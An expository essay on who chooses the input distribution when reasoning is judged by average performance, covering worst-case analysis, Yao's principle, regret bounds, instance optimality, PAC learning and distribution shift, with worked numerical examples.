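# Who chooses the input distribution in average-case standards of good reasoning

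## What it means to judge reasoning by its average performance

An average-case standard scores a reasoner by its expected performance over an input distribution. This distribution specifies how likely the reasoner is to face each question or situation. The reasoner may be a person, a computer program or an institution. School exams work roughly this way, as do the benchmarks companies use to compare AI systems. Computer scientists, learning theorists and students of rationality have each defined the idea precisely in their own way. The usual alternative is a worst-case standard, which scores a reasoner by its performance on the input where it does worst.

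Judging reasoning by its average performance requires weighting the possible inputs, and someone or something has to supply the weights. Changing the weights can reverse which of two reasoners performs better, even if neither changes its answers. Whether reasoning counts as good therefore depends on who chose the input distribution and why.

### The four parts of a standard

A complete average-case standard specifies the questions, the loss (a number for how bad an answer is, lower being better), the limit on resources such as time and memory, and the input distribution. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses computer chess as an example that has all four. The questions are games under tournament rules. The loss is the number of points the program drops. The limit is an ordinary personal computer plus the tournament clock. The input distribution comes from the population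 of grandmasters the program plays, since their habits determine which positions it has to handle. The best program may therefore differ depending on whether its opponents are cautious or reckless.

If D(x) is the probability of question x, a reasoner A gets the score

expected loss of A = sum over all x of D(x) × loss(A, x)

and only reasoners that keep within the resource limit compete. Russell and Subramanian's own formula has the same shape, with environments in place of questions and a utility, where higher is better, in place of the loss.

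In everyday use, people tend to leave out parts of the standard. "The system is 90% accurate" implies a loss (one for a wrong answer, zero for a right one) but gives neither the time allowed nor the mix of questions. Even choosing the loss requires deciding what counts as failure. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes two conventions: an algorithm must always be right but may occasionally run for very long, or it must always finish in time but may occasionally be wrong.

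### Why a limit on time forces a trade

The classical picture of rationality sets no limit on resources, so a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the best expected result at every instant. Russell and Subramanian point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program could in principle find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might need 10^50 times longer than it has, and it would lose on time.

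A more general reason comes from complexity theory, which studies the time, memory and randomness that computational problems require. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that the theory also bears on philosophers' accounts of knowledge and on economic rationality. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves an NP-complete problem exactly on every input.

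Nobody has proved that P and NP differ since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) noted in late November in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative, appeared the same week. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that problem has counted as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the case for a trade does not depend on P ≠ NP, because a reasoner with one second per question fails on any question too long to read in a second.

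A designer can repair an algorithm's failure on any one question by storing the answer. But storage and look-up time are limited, and if P and NP differ, any efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem makes mistakes on infinitely many inputs. The designer therefore has to choose which failures to repair and which to accept.

Ordinary software involves the same kind of decision. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, compares two ways of sorting a list of n items. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n whatever order the items arrive in. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n if the list is already in order, and to n² in general. For a thousand items, ignoring constant factors, MergeSort takes about ten thousand steps, while InsertionSort takes about a thousand if the list is in order and up to a million if it isn't. Roughgarden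 also observes that for almost any pair of algorithms, each beats the other on some inputs. Calling one of them better therefore requires a rule for combining its results on many inputs into one number.

### Two reasoners and a changing mix

Suppose reasoner F is right on 99% of common questions and 20% of rare ones, while reasoner C is right on 95% and 90%. Both keep to the same time limit, and every mistake costs the same. If rare questions make up a share r of the total, then

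F's score = 0.99(1 − r) + 0.20r = 0.99 − 0.79r

C's score = 0.95(1 − r) + 0.90r = 0.95 − 0.05r

The two are equal when r = 0.04/0.74, or about 5.4%. Below that share F wins, and above it C wins.

| Share of rare questions | F | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| 5.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 92.5% |

Changing the loss can change the ranking just as changing the distribution can. If a mistake on a rare question counts ten times as much as one on a common question, the break-even share drops from 5.4% to about 0.6%, and C comes out ahead even when only one question in a hundred is rare. Probability and loss enter the formula only as a product, so someone who isn't allowed to change one can often get the ranking they want by changing the other.

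Published success rates for AI agents depend on the mix of tasks being averaged. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for its own research work, including 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The 46% reflects OpenAI's mix of work. If the two task rates held elsewhere, a team that spent nine-tenths of its assignments on monitoring and the rest on serving code would see about 74% success, and a team with the opposite mix about 30%. Some of the rise since March could also come from a change in which tasks researchers give the agents, but checking this would require the success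 rates for each task in both months.

### Average case against worst case

A worst-case standard does not depend on r. If it is applied to individual questions, F and C tie, because each gets at least one question wrong. If it is applied to the two kinds of question, C wins by 90% to 20% whatever the mix, but someone still has to decide which questions count as common and which as rare.

Ties like this cause problems in computing. A computer keeps a few pages of data in fast memory and must decide which to remove when a new one arrives. Roughgarden notes that for every deterministic policy, there is some sequence of requests in which the requested page is never in fast memory. Worst-case analysis therefore cannot distinguish the policy that textbooks recommend, which removes the page that has gone unused for longest, from policies that typically do worse in practice.

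A good worst-case guarantee, where one is available, is hard to beat because users don't have to know which inputs matter to them. This makes it well suited to a programming language's default sorting routine, for example. But worst-case analysis can mislead when the worst inputs don't arise in practice. The simplex method, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty published contrived problems that force it to run for exponential time. By worst-case analysis alone, the ellipsoid method is better, but it performs much worse in practice.

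Averages can mislead in the other direction, by hiding poor performance on inputs that are rare overall but common for a particular user. QuickSort, another sorting method, splits a list around one chosen item and then sorts the two parts. According to Roughgarden's *Distributional Analysis* (2020), the version that always splits around the first item is fast on average over random orderings but takes time proportional to n² on a list of n items that is already in order. If all orderings of ten items are equally likely, the sorted one has a probability of about one in 3.6 million and barely affects the average. But an office that re-sorts yesterday's file every morning will mostly be sorting lists that are already in order. Claims about "almost all" inputs need the same scrutiny. According to *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026), almost all pairs of graphs (networks of points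 and links) can be compared quickly for identical structure, although no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the worst pairs. This helps users with typical graphs but may not help those whose graphs have unusual symmetry.

No one knows how far apart the two standards can be for NP as a whole. No one has ruled out that every problem in NP is easy on average under every samplable distribution (one whose inputs an efficient randomised program can generate) while some are still hard in the worst case. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family that contains NP, is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n), which is still far from polynomial. Starting from this theorem, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that reaching polynomial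 time is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, and that one broad class of standard proof techniques cannot settle it. So a good average-case score, even one that covers every samplable distribution, does not at present guarantee an efficient worst-case algorithm.

### Who may fix the distribution

Theories that use input distributions apply them to different things. In average-case complexity, each problem has a distribution over its inputs, and the pair counts as easy if some efficient algorithm fails only on inputs with low total probability. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner gets examples from a distribution it does not know, and the rule it learns is tested on that same distribution. In Russell and Subramanian's version of bounded rationality, the goal is to find the program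 with the best average result over a distribution of environments, among the programs a given machine can run.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the paper that founded PAC learning, assumes that the examples have a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature". Nobody picks it to help or hurt the learner. It also doesn't have to be written down, which is convenient because, as Impagliazzo (1995) remarks in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterise.

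Russell and Subramanian let the designer choose the distribution. The designer assigns a probability to each environment they consider possible, then designs for average performance across them. Designers may know the application better than anyone, but they also have a reason to prefer distributions that make the mathematics manageable. Roughgarden warns that these may be the simplest distributions rather than realistic ones.

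An evaluator may be someone else, such as an exam board, a regulator, a customer, or the author of a benchmark. Evaluators often fix a distribution without mentioning a probability. Someone who writes a test of 500 questions and includes five rare ones has set r at 1%, even if they never thought about it.

An opponent can also choose the distribution. Impagliazzo retells the story of the schoolteacher who told the young Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In his imagined sequel, the humiliated teacher, whom he calls Grouse, devotes himself to inventing problems that Gauss cannot solve. Cryptography depends on doing what Grouse wants to do, since a code-maker needs a way to generate problems that are almost all hard for an eavesdropper. A worst-case standard is the extreme version, in which an opponent who knows the algorithm puts all the probability on its worst input. Roughgarden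 calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and finds it rather paranoid outside security. Smoothed analysis is a compromise between the worst-case and average-case standards, in which an adversary picks an input and random noise then shifts it slightly.

Finally, the reasoner may change the distribution by its actions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts the fastest route. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route jams and the prediction becomes false. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which set out the theory, defines a stable point at which predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, rather than the outcomes in past data. Testing such a reasoner on last year's records measures its performance on a distribution that its deployment will replace.

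### Three questions for any choice

Justifying the distribution for F and C requires evidence that rare questions make up less than 5.4% of the total, or more. A short record gives only limited support. If the true share were exactly 5.4%, a run of fifty questions would still contain no rare ones about one time in sixteen.

Asking who gains from changing the input distribution also helps. Cutting the share of rare questions in a test from 10% to 1% moves F from more than three points behind C to more than three points ahead. A company that sells F and sits on the committee that writes the test clearly benefits from that cut, and may well have respectable arguments for it.

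The assumed distribution may be wrong. Roughgarden discusses a game in which prizes appear one at a time and the player must either take each one, ending the game, or give it up for good. The best possible rule sets a separate threshold for every stage, calculated from the assumed distribution of each prize, and nobody can say in general how well it performs if those assumptions are wrong. A simpler rule uses one threshold throughout, set so that there is an even chance that some prize reaches it. This rule earns on average at least half of what a player who foresaw every prize would earn, and its threshold stays the same if the prizes come in a different order. F and C differ in a similar way. C scores at most four points below F, which happens when no rare questions come up, but F can score as many as seventy points below C when every question is rare.

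## Deciding whether the standard needs a distribution at all

Anyone who chooses an input distribution has to defend it, so it makes sense to check first whether a standard without one would do. Candidates include worst-case standards, regret bounds and instance optimality. A regret bound compares the reasoner with a fixed group of rivals on whatever sequence of inputs arrives. Instance optimality requires an algorithm to match every correct rival on every input. None of these standards requires an estimate of how often each question arises, but each has drawbacks and still leaves someone to make a choice that can decide the verdict.

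### A worst case is an average that an opponent picks

Suppose there are two possible inputs, x and y, and two algorithms with these costs:

| | Input x | Input y |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1 | 4 |
| Algorithm B | 3 | 2 |

A's worst cost is 4 and B's is 3, so a worst-case standard prefers B. But a user who is willing to toss coins can do better than either. If the user runs A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected costs are

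on x: p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

on y: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Raising p lowers the expected loss on x and raises it on y. At p = 1/4, the expected loss is 2.5 on both inputs. Any other p gives an expected loss above 2.5 on one of them.

Now suppose an opponent chooses the input, picking x with probability q. A then averages 4 − 3q and B averages 2 + q. The opponent wants to make the lower of these two averages as high as possible, so they choose q = 1/2, where both are 2.5. Against this distribution, no algorithm or mix of algorithms averages below 2.5.

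The two answers agree because of a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. If there are finitely many algorithms and inputs, the best randomised algorithm's expected running time on its worst input equals the best deterministic algorithm's average running time on the hardest distribution. The first can't be lower than the second, because a randomised algorithm takes at least as long on its worst input as it does on average over any distribution. That average is a weighted average of the deterministic algorithms' average times, so it can't be lower than the best of them. The reverse inequality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

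A worst-case guarantee for a randomised algorithm is therefore an average over a distribution that an opponent has chosen. The opponent knows the program but not the results of its coin flips. An opponent who could see those results first would raise the guaranteed cost in the example back to 3.

Researchers mostly use the principle to prove that a problem is hard. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026), for example, uses it to find limits on algorithms that study a matrix without using its transpose. Such a proof needs only one distribution on which every deterministic algorithm does badly, and this distribution doesn't have to resemble real data. The hardest distribution can also depend on the loss. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, note that a distribution that makes it hard to be right most of the time may make it trivial to do slightly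 better than guessing. They prove a version of the principle in which a single distribution is hard at every level of error.

An opponent's distribution can leave out patterns found in real inputs, as the earlier example of a computer's fast memory shows. Suppose the fast memory holds 100 pages, and each request is equally likely to be for any of 101 pages. Every policy that can't see the future will miss about one request in 101, while a planner who knew all the requests in advance would miss only about one in 524. By Yao's principle, every randomised policy therefore has sequences on which it misses about five times as often as the planner. But real programs, unlike these random requests, tend to reuse recent pages, which is why the textbook policy of removing the longest-unused page works well.

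A standard can include this regularity without using probabilities. Roughgarden describes a theorem by Albers and colleagues that assumes a limit on how many different pages can appear in a run of requests of a given length. If any n consecutive requests involve at most about √n different pages, and the fast memory holds 10,000 pages, the textbook policy always misses fewer than 1% of requests in the long run. No deterministic policy has a better guarantee. Removing whichever page arrived first does worse under some limits of this kind. This is still a worst-case standard, but someone has to choose which sequences it covers.

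Guarding against the worst case can also worsen average performance when no opponent is choosing the inputs. If 90% of inputs in the two-algorithm example are x, A averages 1.3, while the cautious mix still averages 2.5.

### Doing nearly as well as the best adviser

We can judge a reasoner that answers a long series of questions by a less pessimistic standard called regret, which is how much worse it did over the whole series than the best member of a fixed comparison group. Each member of the group also answers every question. Hard questions raise the members' losses too, so a reasoner can have low regret even when its own losses are high.

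Low regret on every sequence requires some randomness. Suppose one adviser always answers yes and the other always answers no. An opponent who knows the reasoner's deterministic rule can make it wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while the better adviser is wrong in at most 5,000. The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, avoids this. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) sets out a general version, which with equal starting weights works as follows:

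1. Give each of the N advisers a weight of 1.
2. Pick an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow their advice.
3. Find out what each adviser's advice would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), then return to step 2 for the next round.

The number η, called the learning rate, controls how quickly an adviser loses influence after a mistake. According to a theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

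(ln N)/η + Tη/8

Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the bound, which becomes √((T/2) ln N). With 16 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118 extra mistakes. The learning rate is then about 0.047, so each mistake reduces an adviser's weight by 4.6%. If the best adviser makes 1,000 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most about 1,118 on average, whatever the sequence.

The proof follows the total weight of all the advisers. It starts at N and can never fall below the weight of the best adviser, which ends at e^(−ηL*), where L* is that adviser's total loss. A round in which the algorithm's expected loss is ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Writing L for the algorithm's expected loss over all T rounds, this gives

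e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8)

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound on L − L*. The argument requires no assumption about where the losses came from.

In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) construct opponents that force this algorithm's regret up to the bound, so no proof could lower the bound. They also show that a much wider family of algorithms, which can vary the learning rate over time, can't get regret below two-thirds of that bound.

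The rate of extra mistakes depends mainly on the length of the sequence. The bound is 118 extra mistakes over 10,000 rounds, or 1.2%, but about 12 over 100 rounds, or 12%. The number of advisers matters much less, since having a million instead of 16 raises the bound for 10,000 rounds only to about 263.

The comparison group is a choice that's easy to miss. If all 16 advisers are wrong on at least 40% of questions, the bound allows the reasoner to be wrong on 41%, and a vendor could still advertise its low regret. Including every possible strategy doesn't help. One of the 2^10,000 ways to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions is perfect, but with a group that large the bound is about 5,900 mistakes, more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. Someone therefore has to limit the group. Logical induction, for example, compares guesses about unfinished calculations only with efficiently computable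 betting strategies.

A probability distribution can also come back in through the starting weights, and whoever sets them decides which adviser the reasoner will learn to match most quickly. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the algorithm using a prior distribution over advisers, which need not give them equal weight. Suppose one favourite gets half the starting weight and the other 15 share the rest equally. With the same learning rate, the proof above gives a bound of about 74 extra mistakes relative to the favourite and about 131 relative to any of the others.

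### When answers change later questions

Regret is a poor guide when the reasoner's own actions affect what it faces later. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an example in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. An opponent picks an action, y. If the player's first action is y, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0 from then on.

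A player who opens with y loses every later round, yet has zero regret under the standard definition. That definition compares the player's loss with what other actions would have lost in the rounds as they occurred, and in those rounds every action had the same loss. But a player who had used some other action from the beginning would have lost nothing. Policy regret instead compares the player's loss with the loss from the best fixed course of action, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted to it.

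No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent of this kind. If there are 16 possible actions, any player's most likely opening action has a probability of at least 1/16. An opponent who picks that action as y causes an expected policy regret of at least about 625 over 10,000 rounds, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A designer can also exploit the standard definition of regret. Suppose one action always makes the opponent assign the maximum loss to every action in the next round. An algorithm that keeps playing it will do terribly, but its regret will stop growing because the alternatives look equally bad. Arora and colleagues remark that it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Similarly, a customer-service program that offends people in its first reply could stop its regret from growing, if no later reply would have satisfied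 them.

Batching is a remedy when the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m actions. The reasoner repeats each action for more than m rounds and learns from the batch's average loss. If ordinary regret grows like √T without batching, policy regret with batching grows like T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory. Someone has to judge whether this assumption is true, and it is false for a customer who never forgives a bad first answer.

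### Matching every correct rival on every input

Instance optimality is the most demanding of these standards. Fagin, Lotem and Naor, in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, call an algorithm instance optimal if there are constants c and c′ such that, on every input, it uses at most c times the resources of any competing algorithm in a chosen class, plus c′. The competing algorithms must be correct on all inputs, but each can be especially efficient on one.

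Their main example is an algorithm for finding the best items in a database. Suppose a diner wants the restaurant with the highest overall grade, defined as the lower of its grades for food and value. One list ranks restaurants by food and another by value. The algorithm reads both from the top, looking up each restaurant's other grade as it goes. The food list starts with P at 0.90 and the value list with Q at 0.85. P's grade for value is only 0.20, but Q's grade for food is 0.80, so Q leads with an overall grade of 0.80. An unseen restaurant could still have an overall grade of 0.85, so the algorithm reads the next line, which has Q at 0.80 for food and R at 0.70 for value. No unseen restaurant can now have an overall grade above 0.70, so the algorithm stops and returns Q, however many restaurants remain unread.

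A rival that stopped after the first line would give the wrong answer on some other database, where an unseen restaurant scores 0.85 on both lists. Fagin and colleagues use this idea to prove that, with two lists, their algorithm takes at most four times as many steps as any rival, plus a constant, if reading the next entry and looking up a grade each count as one step.

The proof excludes rival algorithms that make "wild guesses", meaning that they look up a restaurant before meeting it on a list. If the best restaurant is in the middle of both lists, a lucky guesser can find it and confirm it with two look-ups, while an algorithm that reads from the top may have to go through half of each list. If guessers are included, no algorithm is instance optimal for this problem, so the result depends on an easily overlooked choice about which rivals to allow.

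*Min-Entropic Optimality* (Arnon and Grossman, 2021) explains why no problem that requires more than linear time in the worst case has an instance-optimal algorithm. For any correct algorithm and any input on which it is slow, a rival algorithm can store that input with its answer, compare each new input with the stored one, and run the original algorithm if they differ. The rival is always correct, and on the stored input it needs only enough time to read it.

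Some easier problems also have no instance-optimal algorithm. *Instance-Optimality of Bidirectional PageRank Estimation* (Thorup and Wang, 2025) considers checking whether a list of n entries contains a duplicate. A rival algorithm can begin by comparing two positions that happen to hold a duplicate, so an instance-optimal algorithm would have to find any duplicate within some fixed number of steps. It could then answer "no" whenever it reached that limit, which would solve the problem without reading most of the list, and that is impossible. By a similar argument, an instance-optimal algorithm for any NP-hard yes-or-no problem would imply P = NP. *Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection* (2025) calls true instance optimality "almost always provably unattainable."

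Whether instance optimality is attainable can depend on details of the problem. *Bidirectional Dijkstra's Algorithm is Instance-Optimal* (2024) proves it for a method that finds the shortest route by searching from both ends. Thorup and Wang point out that the result relies on allowing several roads of different lengths between the same two towns, which forces rival algorithms to check for a shorter one. If every road has length 1, a rival can return a direct road without checking any others.

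Whether an algorithm can be instance optimal also depends on what information the algorithms have. *Instance-Optimality of Single-Pair Personalized PageRank* (Bertram, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the chance that a random walk from one point in a network ends at another. Its algorithm is instance optimal, up to logarithmic factors, if no algorithm knows the size of the network. If the size is known, no algorithm can achieve this on all dense networks, because the extra information helps specialised algorithms more than it helps a general one.

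Weaker versions of the standard are easier to meet. Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, require the best possible performance on every map, measured with the worst road lengths for that map. Dijkstra's algorithm for listing places by distance meets this standard with a suitable data structure. Arnon and Grossman instead require an algorithm to compete on average under every distribution that gives no single input a probability above 2^(−k), so whoever sets k decides how concentrated the inputs may be. Setting k to zero gives instance optimality, and setting it to the length of the input in bits leaves only the uniform distribution.

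Accepting a distribution can also make an optimal algorithm possible. An algorithm can match every rival by running many programs side by side and taking the first answer, but there is no general way to tell which programs are correct. With a distribution, it can draw sample inputs and estimate how often each program is wrong. Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal heuristic algorithms for the image of an injective function*, use this method to recognise the possible outputs of a function that never gives two inputs the same output. Their algorithm matches every rival up to a polynomial factor, provided it may be wrong on a small fraction of uniformly random inputs. At the time, nobody knew of an error-free optimal algorithm for any yes-or-no problem in NP but outside P.

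### A test for doing without a distribution

The test starts with the largest loss users can accept. In the two-algorithm example, a user who can accept an average loss of 2.5 can use the random mix and ignore the distribution. One who faces a single input and couldn't survive a loss of 4 should run B. If the limit is an average of 2, no choice of algorithm or mix guarantees this for every distribution, but A meets the limit whenever x makes up at least two-thirds of inputs. The user then only needs evidence about whether x's share is that high, which is easier to get than an exact figure. A user who needs 85% accuracy on both common and rare questions can choose reasoner C from the earlier example without estimating how many questions are rare, because C gets at least 90% on each.

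If the worst-case guarantee is too weak and the questions come in a long series, a regret bound may be enough. At least one adviser has to be good enough for the users, the reasoner has to learn the loss each adviser's answer would have incurred, and the reasoner's answers must not change later questions. With N advisers, keeping average regret below a fraction ε takes about (ln N)/(2ε²) rounds. For 16 advisers, that is about 550 rounds for 5% and about 14,000 for 1%.

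A user considering instance optimality can ask how much work it would take to confirm a correct answer that someone else supplied. Fagin and colleagues observe that an instance-optimal algorithm does essentially as much work as the shortest proof that its answer is right. Looking up a name in a sorted list of a million takes up to 20 steps by repeated halving, but confirming a supplied position takes one, so a search algorithm can't match every rival that happens to check the right position first. If confirming an answer takes much less work than finding it, the user has to exclude these lucky rivals or give up this standard.

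A user whose problem fails all of these checks needs an input distribution. Roughgarden thinks a specific distribution is a good basis for judging algorithms when people understand the inputs well, for instance because they have plenty of recent, representative data.

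## Leaving the distribution unknown: guarantees for learning from examples

A user who can't describe an input distribution may still be able to draw examples from it. A hospital, for instance, can't list the probability of every possible lung scan, but it has last year's scans and the diagnoses that followed. PAC learning applies here because it doesn't require anyone to specify the distribution. Its guarantee covers future inputs from the same source as the examples, so whoever chooses that source also chooses which inputs the guarantee covers.

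### Learning without knowing the probabilities

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Someone draws marbles at random and wants the types they have seen to make up more than 99% of the urn. For a 99% chance of success, Valiant's bound is 2h(S + ln h) draws with h = 100, or about 2,900 draws for ten types. While the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a new type, and there are only ten to find. The sample may miss rare types, but those are also unlikely to come up later. The person drawing therefore doesn't need to know the proportions.

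PAC learning extends this from types of marble to rules. One rule f in a class H gives the right answer to every input. The learner gets m independent inputs from a distribution D, together with f's answers, and returns a rule h. It succeeds if, for every f in H and every D, with probability at least 1 − δ, h has error at most ε on new inputs from D. In the name, "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Valiant also requires the learner to run in polynomial time.

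If H is finite, a learner can return any rule that fits all its examples. Aaronson gives a short proof that this works, in which a rule is bad if its error under D is more than ε.

1. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
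3. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

The bound does not depend on D. With about a million rules (2^20), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or 370 examples. Squaring the number of rules to about a trillion raises it to 647, and cutting δ to one in a million instead raises it to 554. Reducing ε to 0.01 has a larger effect, raising the bound to 1,847 examples.

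Choosing H is much like choosing the comparison group for regret. The bound assumes that H contains a rule that is always right. This is easier to believe when H is large, but a larger H requires more examples. If H contains every possible rule, the examples give no information about unseen inputs, a point the no-free-lunch theorems make precise.

For infinite classes, a number called the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for some distributions no finite number of examples is enough.

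### The problem of induction

David Hume pointed out that learning from the past seems to have no logical justification. Aaronson asks, for example, why seeing 500 ravens, all black, gives us any reason to expect the next one to be black. He argues that PAC learning provides part of an answer, because it describes a nontrivial class of situations in which induction works with high probability. If more than 1% of the ravens in some source were not black, 500 random ravens from it would all be black less than 0.7% of the time. A policy of concluding from such a sample that at least 99% of the source's ravens are black will therefore rarely mislead.

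The bound also partly justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. A class is small exactly when a short code can pick out any rule in it, and a rule from a small class can be learned from few examples. PAC learning only requires deciding which hypotheses to consider, whereas a Bayesian has to assign each one a probability. But as Aaronson points out, PAC learning requires an assumption about the distribution of observations that a Bayesian doesn't need.

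The bound doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits the data. For some natural problems, such as inferring the rules of a formal language from examples of correct and incorrect sentences, an efficient method for finding such a rule would also break widely used cryptosystems such as RSA.

Aaronson considers the assumption of a single source the most serious drawback. It suits a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. In Nelson Goodman's riddle, for example, the hypothesis that emeralds are green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards fits every emerald seen so far. If the source consists of emeralds that people examine before 2030, this hypothesis and the ordinary one both have zero error and differ only on emeralds from outside the source, so the PAC guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

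### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Suppose a learner has 1% error on the source distribution because it is wrong on every input of one kind, and that kind makes up 1% of the inputs. On a distribution where that kind makes up half of the inputs, the learner's error is at least 50%, even though its answers haven't changed.

A general bound follows from the largest ratio between the two distributions. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and Λ a number such that Q(x) ≤ Λ × P(x) for every input x. Then

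error under Q = sum of Q(x) over the inputs the learner gets wrong ≤ Λ × error under P

In the example, Λ is 50 and the bound of 50 × 1% is exact. The bound can be loose in other cases. When the share of rare questions rises from 1% to 50%, the error of reasoner F from the earlier example rises from 1.8% to 40.5%, while the bound is 50 × 1.8%, or 90%.

The ratio also determines how much more data the learner needs to protect against shift. To guarantee 5% error under every Q with a ratio of at most 50, the learner needs an error of 0.1% under P. For a million rules, that takes about 18,500 examples instead of 370. If Q includes inputs that P never produces, no finite ratio exists and no amount of data from P is enough. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19.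 The learner's own answers can also change the source, as when the navigation service's advice causes jams.

Another standard bound, which Stavropoulos (2026) sets out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, stays useful even when some test inputs never occur in training:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training inputs to test inputs, in the rate at which h disagrees with any other single rule in H. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs. λ is the lowest total of training error and test error that any single rule in H achieves, so it measures how well one rule can do on both distributions. Estimating λ generally requires correct labels for inputs from the test distribution.

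In an extreme case, the inputs stay the same but every right answer flips. Any rule is then wrong on each input in exactly one of the two places, so λ is 100%, yet the unlabelled inputs look identical. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to judge whether the right answers could have changed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider such a change unlikely for detecting illegal images, because US law defines them by the image alone, but a new law could change the answers.

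### The price of covering every distribution

The sample bound holds for every distribution, but guarantees of finding a good rule in reasonable time often don't. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold, like a points system for loan applications. No points system is likely to fit every past applicant, so researchers study agnostic learning, which doesn't assume that some rule in H is always right. The learner must find a rule whose error is within ε of the lowest error of any rule in H.

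Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, report that decades of research had produced no agnostic learner for halfspaces that works on arbitrary distributions and takes less than exponential time in the number of features, n. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, also describe the general problem as intractable. If each feature independently follows a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a learner can finish in time n^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100.

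The Gaussian assumption helps because a low-degree polynomial can then approximate any halfspace well on average, and fitting polynomials to data is a routine calculation. The approximation is worst near the threshold, where an arbitrary distribution could put all its inputs. The gap between Gaussian and arbitrary distributions is even larger for convex sets, which are regions without dents or holes. A learner can handle them in time n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) under the Gaussian distribution, but no finite number of examples is enough if the distribution can be anything.

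Relaxing the benchmark can also save time. Stavropoulos notes that under the Gaussian distribution, a learner can achieve error at most 1.1 times that of the best halfspace, plus ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Someone setting a standard may find it easier to accept about 11% error where the best halfspace has 10% than to defend a much slower computation.

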